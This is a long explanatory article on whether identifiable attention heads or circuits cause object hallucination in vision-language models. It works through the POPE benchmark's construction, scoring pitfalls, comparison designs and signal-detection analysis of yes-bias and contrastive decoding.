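# Do identifiable internal circuits cause object hallucination in vision-language models? The evidence from POPE-style questions

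## What would it mean for a circuit to cause object hallucination?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image as well as text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about them and extract text from documents. A characteristic mistake of these models is to report things that the picture does not contain. For example, if a photograph shows a table laid with plates, glasses and a tablecloth but no chair, a VLM might still answer "yes" when a user asks "Is there a chair in the image?"

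An object hallucination occurs when a model states, or agrees, that an object is in an image when it is not, such as by answering "yes" when asked whether there is a chair in an image without one. Answering "no" when a chair is in plain view is a different error, a missed object. The chair question is the standard example of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They used the term only for whole objects and left wrong colours, counts and positions to other work.

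Several research groups have looked inside the network for what produces the "yes". *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "hallucination heads", and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hallucination pathway". Both terms refer to a limited set of parts that push the model towards reporting objects that are not in the image. The claim that such parts exist can mean several things, and telling them apart requires following the chair question through the model.

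### From the photograph to "yes"

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The connector, often a network of two layers, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), the connector in LLaVA, an open model that many hallucination studies use, keeps one vector per patch, whereas the connector in Qwen2.5-VL merges four neighbouring patches into one. Each resulting vector is an image token, and it takes up a place in the model's input as a word or piece of a word does.

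So the language model receives one long sequence, the image tokens first and then the words "Is there a chair in the image?". Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, set out the steps that follow. Each position in the sequence holds a vector, and each layer of the model changes that vector by adding to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

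The running total is the residual stream. No layer overwrites it; a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

The attention sublayer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention can move information about the photograph from the image tokens to the end of the question, where the answer forms. Because the image comes before the question and heads can't draw on later positions, the model processes the image tokens identically whether the user asks about a chair or a fork. It can single out the evidence about chairs only at positions after the image.

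After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one vector for each word in its vocabulary, which gives every word a score, or logit. Suppose that for the chair question, "yes" gets 11.2 and "no" gets 10.4. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer, "no", minus the score of the incorrect one. Here it is 10.4 − 11.2 = −0.8, which makes "yes" about 2.2 times as probable as "no".

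Because the residual stream is a sum, we can split the −0.8 into contributions from each head and each MLP sublayer, such as −0.3 from one head and +0.1 from one sublayer, if we ignore a normalisation step that rescales the vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls this additive view central to the field. These are only direct contributions, so looking for the few that pull the total below zero can miss components that affect the answer indirectly. A head in layer 5, for example, may add almost nothing to either score and still decide the answer, because later parts of the network take its output as their input.

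In this kind of work, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately: an attention head, a whole attention sublayer or an MLP sublayer. Whether a circuit counts as small depends on which unit is used. LLaVA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, as Yang and colleagues note, so it has 1,024 heads but only 64 sublayers. A circuit of ten components would be about 1% of the model if they were heads and about 16% if they were sublayers.

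Some VLMs bring in the image through dedicated cross-attention layers, so image tokens need not join the word sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes placing one of these layers after every fourth ordinary attention layer, where the text positions draw directly on the encoder's output. Llama-3.2-Vision, one of the five models that Liu and colleagues study, has eight such layers among its 40, and a researcher knows in advance that image information enters there. Qwen3-VL takes the image as tokens but also adds image features at the first three language-model layers, as the Qwen Team (2025) describe in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, found that models with such extra entry points use them very differently. Because of these differences, a circuit in one design may have no direct counterpart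 in another.

### Four meanings of "localised"

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or other internal units, its edges are flows of information between them, and together they contribute to a particular behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the circuit for a task is the smallest subgraph that behaves as the whole model does. Researchers test this by replacing the activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered input and checking whether the behaviour survives. This standard was developed around things that language models do well, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Hallucination is a mistake, so its circuit would have to produce the wrong "yes" by itself. Even a circuit that did this might not be unique, since *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that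 the recovered circuit may shift with the method, the data and the choice among equally faithful subgraphs.

Researchers often claim less than a full circuit. They say that they have localised the error in some component, and that word covers four claims of very unequal strength:

1. Detection: the component's activity differs enough between right and wrong answers to tell them apart.
2. Influence: changing the component's activity changes the answer.
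3. Necessity: without the component, the model does not make the error.
4. Specificity: the component serves this error and little else.

A component's activity can detect hallucinations even if nothing else on the list is true of that component. For example, an MLP sublayer might become more active whenever the picture shows a meal. Given 100 photographs without chairs, 50 of dining tables and 50 of streets, the model might wrongly answer "yes" to the chair question for 20 of the tables and 2 of the streets. An alarm on this sublayer would go off for all 50 tables, catching 20 of the 22 hallucinations and raising 30 false alarms. Yet later components may use the sublayer only to favour words such as "dinner" in captions, while attention heads that respond independently to the tablecloth cause the wrong "yes". Resetting the sublayer would then leave all 22 answers at "yes". The alarm works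 because the same photographs drive both the sublayer and the mistake. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activity), which can establish that information is present but not that the model uses it.

It is also easy to flip the answer near the end of the network, where a large enough push towards "no" will work almost anywhere, including at components that had no part in the mistake. A flipped answer shows that the component is connected to the output, which isn't enough to show that the error came from there.

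Researchers usually test necessity by ablation, removing the component's output and checking whether the wrong "yes" goes away. A component that carries the error may fail this test because other components carry it too. A component may also pass because the model can't give a sensible answer without it. For example, the heads that bring the word "chair" to the final position are necessary for the wrong "yes", but also for every right answer about chairs. Necessity also doesn't imply sufficiency, which is the ability to produce the behaviour with everything else neutralised. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

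Specificity would distinguish a hallucination circuit from components used to answer questions in general. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it by dividing the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose ablating a head moves the logit difference by 2 points on the target, wrong "yes" answers, and by 2 points on each of three controls: correct "yes" answers, questions about colour and questions about counting. The score is 2/8, or 0.25, the same as for any component that affects all four behaviours equally. If the three control effects shrink to 0.1 each, the score rises to 2/2.3, or 0.87.

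The result depends on the controls. Tests that use yes-or-no questions need to include some whose correct answer is "yes". Otherwise, a component that raises the "yes" score whatever the picture shows will look like a source of hallucination, because researchers have tested it only on pictures that lack the object in question. Even with these controls, a perfect score would be surprising because, as Yang and colleagues caution, attention heads often influence several behaviours at once.

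### Rival accounts of the wrong "yes"

The simplest account is that a small, dedicated circuit causes object hallucination. The language model has learned from text that tables come with chairs, an expectation called a language prior. A few attention heads carry this prior to the final position, where it outweighs the visual evidence. If this account is right, ablating those heads should remove the wrong "yes" answers and leave the right answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues lean toward this view, concluding that hallucinations are "likely to stem from certain modules".

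Even before any experiment, there is reason to doubt that a circuit would be specific to hallucination. Training doesn't obviously reward machinery for making mistakes, but it does reward guessing from context, because a wooden bar above a tablecloth usually does belong to a chair. If the heads make these guesses, switching them off would remove right guesses along with wrong ones, and the claim of specificity would fail.

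The expectation might also be spread across many components. Suppose that the model would otherwise favour "no" by 0.7, and that five components each add 0.3 in favour of "yes". The total is −0.8, as before. Without any one of the five, "yes" still wins by 0.5, and the answer changes only when three are removed. No single component is necessary for the error, although together they cause it. In the purer form of redundancy that Liu and colleagues describe, the components all carry the same evidence, so the signal survives when one is removed. A researcher who ablates them one at a time could then find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

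The language model may instead be working normally on bad input. For example, a coat over the end of a sideboard might yield image tokens much like those of a chair. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. The encoder may miss or misinterpret details, or the connector may fail to align good visual features with word meanings. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that the main cause lies in the encoder or the connector, and that the language model answers faithfully when it gets a correct description. If they are right, a wrong "yes" and a right "yes" could depend on the same language-model components. Ablation would then reveal many language-model components that are necessary for the wrong "yes" but none that are specific to it.

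"Object hallucination" may also cover several different things. A model might report a chair at a table because of a language prior, mistake a coat for a chair because its visual information is poor, or give some other wrong answer because of yes-bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. To characterise a task as a whole, researchers average a component's effect over many questions. This reduces noise but also mixes mechanisms, so the resulting circuit may describe the most common kind of error or an average that fits none of them. The causes can also combine. When visual evidence is weak, a prior that strong evidence would have overridden can influence the answer, and several redundant components may carry that prior.

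What to do about hallucinations depends on which of these is true. A monitor can work for a while using a component that predicts errors without helping to cause them. The alarm on the meal-sensitive sublayer is useful as long as most errors involve dining tables, but it would miss errors in photographs of offices, where the hallucinated object is more likely to be a keyboard. An alarm on a component that helps produce the error is more likely to work on other kinds of images.

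If a dedicated circuit causes hallucination, an operator can repair the model by turning down a few components while it runs, without retraining. If the mechanism is redundant, the operator would have to change many components at once, and if the cause is poor visual information, the repair would have to be made in the encoder or the connector. Researchers usually check a suggested component by editing it, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that a successful edit does not show that the component was the only place to make it, or the best one. A repair that merely makes the model answer "no" more often would also replace hallucinations with missed objects. Li and colleagues note that in autonomous driving, misperceiving the surroundings can lead to dangerous decisions. In that setting, missing a real pedestrian can be far more dangerous than seeing an imaginary one.

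## How do POPE questions separate correct answers from hallucinated ones?

To find which components produce a wrong "yes", researchers need hallucinated and correct answers to compare. Before POPE, they usually had a model describe a picture and then checked the description against a list of the objects in the picture.

### Counting hallucinations in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, scored such descriptions with a metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). One version counts objects and the other counts captions:

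CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In one of their examples, a model describes a woman with a cell phone as sitting on a bench, but there is no bench in the image. One of the three objects in the caption (the woman, the phone and the bench) is therefore hallucinated, and the caption's CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. Another model's caption, which mentions only that the woman is talking on a phone, scores 0.

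Software checks the caption by looking up each word in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. The list covers the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or a human-written caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because, with either one alone, the software counted more correct mentions as hallucinations. The annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see.

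The problem with CHAIR is that its value depends heavily on how one asks for the caption. Li and colleagues gave five VLMs two similar requests, first for "a short caption of the image" and then for "a brief description of the given image". The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% for LLaVA and from 25.4% to 76.8% for mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA also went from slightly better than MultiModal-GPT on CHAIRᵢ with the first wording (10.5% against 11.1%) to slightly worse with the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

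Caption length probably explains much of this, since a model can improve its CHAIR score just by writing less. mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in length between the two requests, whereas InstructBLIP's stayed at about eight words and its scores hardly changed. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* when they changed only the maximum output length. With a limit of 64 tokens, 21.0% of a LLaVA model's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 46.2% at 512 tokens. The longer captions also mentioned more of the objects actually present (80.3% against 66.3%).

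POPE avoids this by asking about one object at a time. To test whether its results were more stable, Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the POPE question and four caption requests on LLaVA. The POPE score (F1, defined below) averaged 67.43 with a standard deviation of 0.78, while CHAIRᵢ averaged 13.88 with a standard deviation of 3.22. The standard deviation was therefore about 1% of the average for POPE and 23% for CHAIRᵢ.

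The comparison favors POPE, though, because this early LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.67 however the question is worded, and one of the four wordings produced exactly that score. The score had little room to vary, so the experiment doesn't show how stable POPE is for a model that discriminates between objects.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' yes-or-no answers agree with their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only 5 of them appeared in its captions. Of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned, it answered "yes" for 961. InstructBLIP's answers agreed perfectly with its captions, but those captions were only about eight words long, which left little room for disagreement.

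### Choosing the absent objects

To avoid asking about objects that no model would ever report, such as a zebra on a dining table, Li and colleagues first looked at which objects models hallucinate in captions. For the four models they analysed, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image were among the ten most frequent categories in COCO. If models hallucinated all 80 categories equally often, the figure would be 12.5%. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

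This is consistent with a language prior but doesn't establish one, because the models' training data draw largely on COCO, where chairs and tables often appear together in the images as well as in the text. The visual parts of a model could also have learned the association.

POPE turns these findings into questions. It uses 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, each with more than three annotated objects, and asks six questions about each photograph. Three are about objects that are there and three about objects that aren't. The benchmark has three versions, or splits, which choose the absent objects differently:

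- Random: any categories that the photograph lacks.
- Popular: the three most frequent categories in the dataset that the photograph lacks.
- Adversarial: categories that the photograph lacks but that most often occur together with the objects in it.

Each split has 3,000 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". Many later studies, including one by Xing and colleagues, add photographs from two other datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions.

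The adversarial choice is simple enough to do by hand. As Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, POPE takes one present object at a time and pairs it with the absent object most closely related to it. One photograph in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, comes with questions about a dog, a dining table and a bed, all of them present. Suppose that the co-occurrence counts, the numbers of images in which two categories appear together, are as follows (the numbers are invented):

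| Present object | with person | with chair | with book |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| dining table | 70 | 58 | 9 |
| bed | 19 | 12 | 15 |

Dogs appear most often with people, and there is no person in the photograph, so the first absent-object question is "Is there a person in the image?". Dining tables also appear most often with people, but we have already used that question, so we take the next category and ask "Is there a chair in the image?". For the bed, person is again already used, and the next category is book. The real dataset asks about these three absent objects for this photograph.

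The procedure uses only category counts, not the photograph, and some of the questions are odd. Among the first 100 adversarial questions in the Hugging Face copy, 50 are about absent objects, and 11 of those are about a car. In ten of the 11, the object paired with the car is a person. One of these photographs shows someone with skis and a snowboard, a scene unlikely to suggest a car. Because people and cars are common throughout COCO, the adversarial split also overlaps with the popular one. A wrong "yes" on an adversarial question is therefore weaker evidence that the context misled the model than the split's name implies.

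### Four outcomes, five scores

Each question has one of four outcomes. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, counted them for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later and better LLaVA than the one in the 2023 study, on the adversarial split:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | correct yes: 1,174 | missed object: 326 |
| Object absent | wrong yes: 182 | correct no: 1,318 |

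POPE's five scores all follow from these four numbers.

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly: (1,174 + 1,318) ÷ 3,000 = 83.1%.
- Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct: 1,174 ÷ (1,174 + 182) = 86.6%.
- Recall is the share of present objects for which it answers "yes": 1,174 ÷ 1,500 = 78.3%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 82.2%.
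- The yes-rate is the share of all questions that it answers "yes": 1,356 ÷ 3,000 = 45.2%.

The list doesn't include the hallucination rate, which is 182 ÷ 1,500, or 12.1%, but readers can calculate it from a published table. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, it equals twice the yes-rate minus the recall.

F1, which Li and colleagues chose as the main score, can favour the model that hallucinates more. The precision and recall that Xie and colleagues report for two newer models on the adversarial split imply that InternVL3-8B gave 189 wrong "yes" answers and missed 104 objects, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 78 wrong "yes" answers and missed 283 objects. InternVL3-8B hallucinated more than twice as often but has the higher F1 (90.5 against 87.1) because it missed far fewer objects. For this reason, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), which asks POPE-style questions about attributes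 such as colour and material, uses the share of absent attributes answered "yes" as its main measure.

The first published results, from 2023, look very different from those of current models:

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | Yes-rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30 | 50.63 | 50.67 | 66.82 | 98.67 |
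| LLaVA | 54.43 | 52.43 | 50.77 | 66.98 | 99.10 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83 | 68.30 | 66.60 | 71.37 | 66.67 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.73 | 81.37 | 74.37 | 78.45 | 68.97 |

Three of the five models answered "yes" to almost every question, which gave them an accuracy near 50% and an F1 near 67. Researchers therefore could not have used these models to study why a model hallucinates a chair in one photograph but not in another.

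InstructBLIP's accuracy depends on which absent objects the questions ask about. It fell from 88.73% on the random split to 74.37% on the adversarial split, while recall hardly changed (93.93% and 93.33%). Nearly all of the drop came from questions where the model wrongly answered yes about an absent object. It did this 247 times on the random split, 468 times on the popular split and 669 times on the adversarial split, where it hallucinated 45% of the absent objects.

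LLaVA-1.5-7B makes far fewer errors, but they increase in the same order, with 43, 112 and 182 wrong yeses. Xie and colleagues consider POPE increasingly outdated because newer models do so well on it, so they looked for absent objects that would mislead models more. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pick the absent objects that best matched each photograph. On photographs from a larger dataset, with the same present objects in both tests, InternVL3-8B's precision was 77.0% with these absent objects and 83.7% with ones chosen by co-occurrence. So what the photograph looks like can mislead a model more than which objects usually appear together, and this is hard to explain by a language prior alone.

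Some wrong "yes" answers may also come from a bias toward answering yes, or from errors in COCO's labels, which *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) re-examined.

### A single answer to explain

POPE questions are useful to researchers who study the inside of a model because the answer forms in one token at a known position, and the label gives the correct answer. In a caption, a hallucinated object can appear at any position and follows text that the model has written itself, so two hallucinations rarely arise under comparable conditions. Liu and colleagues call questions about whether an object exists "a particularly clean setting", since they also avoid the complications of attributes and relations.

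Researchers can also use the logit difference between the two possible answers as a graded measure. Suppose the chair question produces a logit difference of −0.8 and a question about a cup produces −5. Each counts as one wrong "yes" in the accuracy. If an intervention moves the cup question from −5 to −1, researchers can see the effect in the logit difference but not in the accuracy.

The difference is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's score, so it is "no" minus "yes" when the object is absent and "yes" minus "no" when it is present. A component that adds 0.5 to the score of "yes" on every question therefore contributes −0.5 when the object is absent and +0.5 when it is present, so it looks like a source of hallucination only on the absent-object questions.

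The measured result also depends on which tokens are compared. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several tokens for each answer, with and without a capital letter and with and without a preceding space. When Jayakumar and Thilak put all 9,000 POPE questions to the model, it answered only with the capitalised tokens that include the space. They then compared the scores of the lower-case tokens without the space, as one version of the evaluation code does. On the adversarial split, this changed 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers to "yes" and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the answers the model generated had not changed.

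In 660 of the 924 cases, the object was absent and the model had been right. Researchers who used this readout to label data for a circuit study would mostly be looking for the cause of errors the model never made. Taking the highest score among all the forms of each word solves the problem for this model, and *When Visual Signals Mislead* uses a similar method. Other models need their own token IDs. Qwen2-VL has a different vocabulary from LLaVA-1.5, and using LLaVA-1.5's token IDs on it gave an F1 of 0 even with the full set of forms.

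The choice may also affect comparisons between publications. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers on reducing hallucination, none of which states how the answers were read. These papers report F1 scores from 73.5 to 82.1 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. Differences in prompts, numerical precision or decoding could also explain the spread, and the published figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

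### What each comparison holds constant

To test whether a component is related to hallucination, a researcher can compare its activity on wrong "yes" answers and correct "no" answers, as Liu and colleagues do. The object is absent in both groups, so its presence in the picture can't explain a difference. But the answers differ, so a component that becomes active whenever the model is about to answer "yes" will also differ between the groups, even if it has no special connection with errors.

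Comparing wrong "yes" answers with correct ones removes that problem, since the model gives the same answer in both groups. But the groups now differ in whether the object is in the image. A component that responds to real chairs will be more active when the model correctly answers "yes", and its low activity during hallucinations shows only that the image had no chair.

Using all four outcomes helps. Imagine a component whose activity is 1 for a correct "no", increases by 2 whenever the answer is "yes", and increases by 1 whenever the object is present:

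| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 4 | 2 |
| Object absent | 3 | 1 |

Wrong yeses differ from correct noes (3 against 1) and from correct yeses (3 against 4), so either comparison alone would pick out this component. We can cancel both influences by asking whether the gap between "yes" and "no" is larger for absent objects than for present ones:

(wrong yes − correct no) − (correct yes − missed object) = (3 − 1) − (4 − 2) = 0

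If the component's activity were 5 during wrong yeses, the result would be 2, and adding the separate effects of the answer and the object's presence could no longer explain it. But the component might still be responding to something that wrong yeses and missed objects share, such as uncertainty, because a rise of 1 in its activity for both kinds of error would also give a result of 2. Comparing wrong yeses directly with missed objects, or with correct answers that the model gave by an equally narrow margin, would help test this.

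The photograph and the wording also vary, and POPE allows some control over both. For the photograph with the dog, the table and the bed, a model might wrongly answer "yes" when asked about a chair and correctly answer "no" when asked about a book. If the image comes before the question, the two cases can differ only at positions after the image tokens. This pair doesn't control for the object's name, since the model may treat "chair" and "book" differently in any photograph.

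A researcher can hold the name constant by asking about a chair in two photographs that both lack one, but this changes the image. When the names differ, the wording of the questions is less uniform than it seems. "Dining table" has more words than "chair", and in the Hugging Face copy, the questions about an umbrella and an orange misspell the last word as "imange".

In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers to each of the 9,000 questions and recorded how the attention heads behaved at the answer word. Each word is correct for half of the questions, so the word alone does not reveal whether the answer is right. However, the model would not have given half of the recorded answers.

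### How many hallucinations are left to study

All these comparisons require wrong "yes" answers, and good models produce few. A model that errs on 13% of the 1,500 absent-object questions in a split produces 195 hallucinations and 1,305 correct "no" answers. That rate is typical of recent work; Liu and colleagues report 12.6% to 15.9% for their five models on the adversarial split. The random split would be of little use for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gives only 43 wrong "yes" answers there.

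Researchers can't use all 195 hallucinations to find components, because they need fresh examples to test those components. A test set of 400 absent-object questions would contain about 52 hallucinations. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the rate would be √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400), or about 1.7 percentage points, so another sample of 400 could easily give 10% or 16%. Matching correct and hallucinated answers by object name or photograph leaves fewer usable examples. Across a few dozen kinds of object, 195 hallucinations would average perhaps five or six per kind.

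The questions aren't fully independent either. Each split has three absent-object questions per photograph, so 195 hallucinations could come from as few as 65 photographs. A cluttered dining room may lead the model to report a chair, a cup and a person that aren't there, and all three errors may have the same cause.

Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per photograph and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ were 0.3, the 1,500 questions would carry as much information as about 940 independent ones (1,500 ÷ 1.6).

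Shared photographs can also make a test unreliable. If a researcher divides the questions at random, the chair question about the dining room may be used to choose components and the cup question to test them. A component that merely responds to dining rooms like this one would then pass the test. Testing on the popular or random split doesn't help, because all 9,000 questions are about the same 500 photographs. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the data by image, using 80% to train their detector and 20% to test it, so no photograph appears in both sets.

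## Does a wrong "yes" show that the model failed to see?

A wrong "yes" on POPE means that the model answered "yes" to a question labeled "no". The model may have misread the picture, guessed from the surroundings, or said "yes" because it does so for almost any question. The label may also be wrong and the model's answer correct.

### Models that say "yes" to almost everything

Three of the five models in the 2023 POPE study said "yes" to more than 95% of the questions, and Li and colleagues called them overconfident. Such a model could still have good visual information and fail to use it. A small experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B, posted on an online forum in 2026, suggests that this can happen.

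The experimenter showed the model 39 photographs without a lamp and asked whether there was a lamp in the image. It said "yes" every time, as it did for all 39 photographs that contained one. The experimenter then converted the internal vectors at the image tokens into a ranking of the model's 32,000 vocabulary tokens. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. The absent lamp ranked 111, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430. When the question offered a choice, such as a lamp or a dog, the model chose correctly 38 times out of 39 with the options in one order and 37 times in the other.

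The experimenter concluded that the model had registered the lamp's absence but that its bias toward answering "yes" had overridden that information. The choice question is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model that recognises the dog can answer without checking for a lamp. The rankings come from only one model, 39 images and 13 object categories. Like any probe results, they also don't show that the model uses the information.

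LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't show this tendency in every test. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), it answered "yes" to 41% of 9,000 POPE questions, and to only 5.7% of those about absent objects. The forum experiment used its own wording and placed the question before the image, and either could have affected the result. In *Cure or Poison?* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 99% of the time when researchers wrote the question into the image instead of supplying it as text, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 55%.

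Bendre and colleagues also offer larger-scale evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information about an object's absence even when the model wrongly answers "yes". They trained a classifier on LLaVA's internal activity to predict whether the object was present. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong "yes", the classifier rated the object as more likely to be present for the correct one about 89% of the time. This figure may be too high, because POPE's three splits repeat the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so the training data may contain copies of the test questions.

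### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how readily the observer says "yes". In signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models, an observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the question is whether an image contains a chair, the evidence tends to be stronger when it does, but some images without a chair give stronger evidence than some images with one. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a chair, in units of the evidence's spread. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

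Both follow from the recall, H, and the hallucination rate, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the cases apart, and a negative c means it is biased towards "yes".

The invented example below starts with a model that leans towards "yes" and changes it in two different ways:

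| | Wrong "yes" per 1,000 absent objects | Missed per 1,000 present objects | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 309 | 67 | 81.2% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Constant push towards "no" | 67 | 309 | 81.2% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Better discrimination | 159 | 23 | 90.9% | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The constant push removes 78% of the hallucinations, more than the real improvement does. But it adds one missed object for every hallucination it removes, and the model is no better at distinguishing images with a chair from those without one.

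Real models show the same pattern. InternVL3-8B hallucinates more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the adversarial split, but their published scores imply almost equal sensitivities, 2.6 and 2.5. Their criteria differ more, at −0.17 and +0.37, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinates less mainly because it requires more evidence before saying "yes".

Training can also move the threshold. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), one version of a model, trained on preferences between answers, had slightly higher precision on the adversarial split than the original (90.3% against 89.9%) and slightly lower recall (78.3% against 79.1%). The implied d′ is 2.16 for both. In an extreme case from *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026), ablating the first layer of a model called Liquid reduced its yes-rate on POPE from 78% to 0%. That also removed every hallucination, but the model returned empty text to open-ended requests.

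These calculations assume that the evidence has the same spread in both cases. They also fail when a model always gives the same answer, since z(1) is infinite. A common correction, which *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For the lamp questions, this gives 39.5/40 for both H and F, so d′ is 0 and c is −2.2. This d′ is a poor measure of the model's evidence, because a low enough threshold produces 39 out of 39 for both H and F however good the evidence is.

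When answers are not at such extremes, the criterion and d′ can be separated fairly well. In text-only models, *Represented but misread* (2026) tested prompts designed to shift the bias. In the 14 comparisons where no answers were already at an extreme, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d′ moved reliably in three. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, which would explain how LLaVA-1.5-7B could answer "yes" to every lamp question and still be biased towards "no" on POPE.

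### When a higher score means more hallucinations

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is a widely used method for reducing hallucinations without retraining. The model processes the question twice, once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, where it should depend more on its language prior. At the usual strength, the method combines the scores for each word as follows:

new score = 2 × score with original image − score with noisy image

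If the noise makes the model favour "yes", the subtraction should lower the score of "yes".

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the noise has the opposite effect. On the random split, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 39.2% of the questions with the original images and to only 28.2% with the noisy ones. Subtracting the noisy scores therefore pushed its answers towards "yes". The last three columns below follow from the accuracies and yes-rates in their results:

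| Split | Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Recall | Hallucination rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| Random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| Adversarial | none | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% | 2.05 |
| Adversarial | VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 1.84 |

Sensitivity fell on both splits, but accuracy fell only on the adversarial split, where the model had more room to add hallucinations. On the random split, accuracy rose even though the hallucination rate nearly quadrupled, because the model found many objects it had previously missed.

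Yin and colleagues got similar gains from changes that can't improve perception. Turning every close call into a "yes" raised accuracy on the random split to 89.6%, and telling the model to answer "yes" if possible raised it to 87.6%. Bendre and colleagues added 0.84 to the score of "yes" on every question. This gave 86.9% accuracy over the three splits, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model and 85.0% for VCD. They also found that VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes".

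Some wrong "yes" answers occur because many evaluations draw the answer at random according to the model's probabilities. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about an absent cell phone. About one draw in eleven would count as a hallucination, although the model gives the right answer a much higher probability. Much of VCD's gain in such evaluations comes from its rule for discarding unlikely words. A circuit study can avoid the problem by always taking the answer with the higher score.

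### Errors in the answer key

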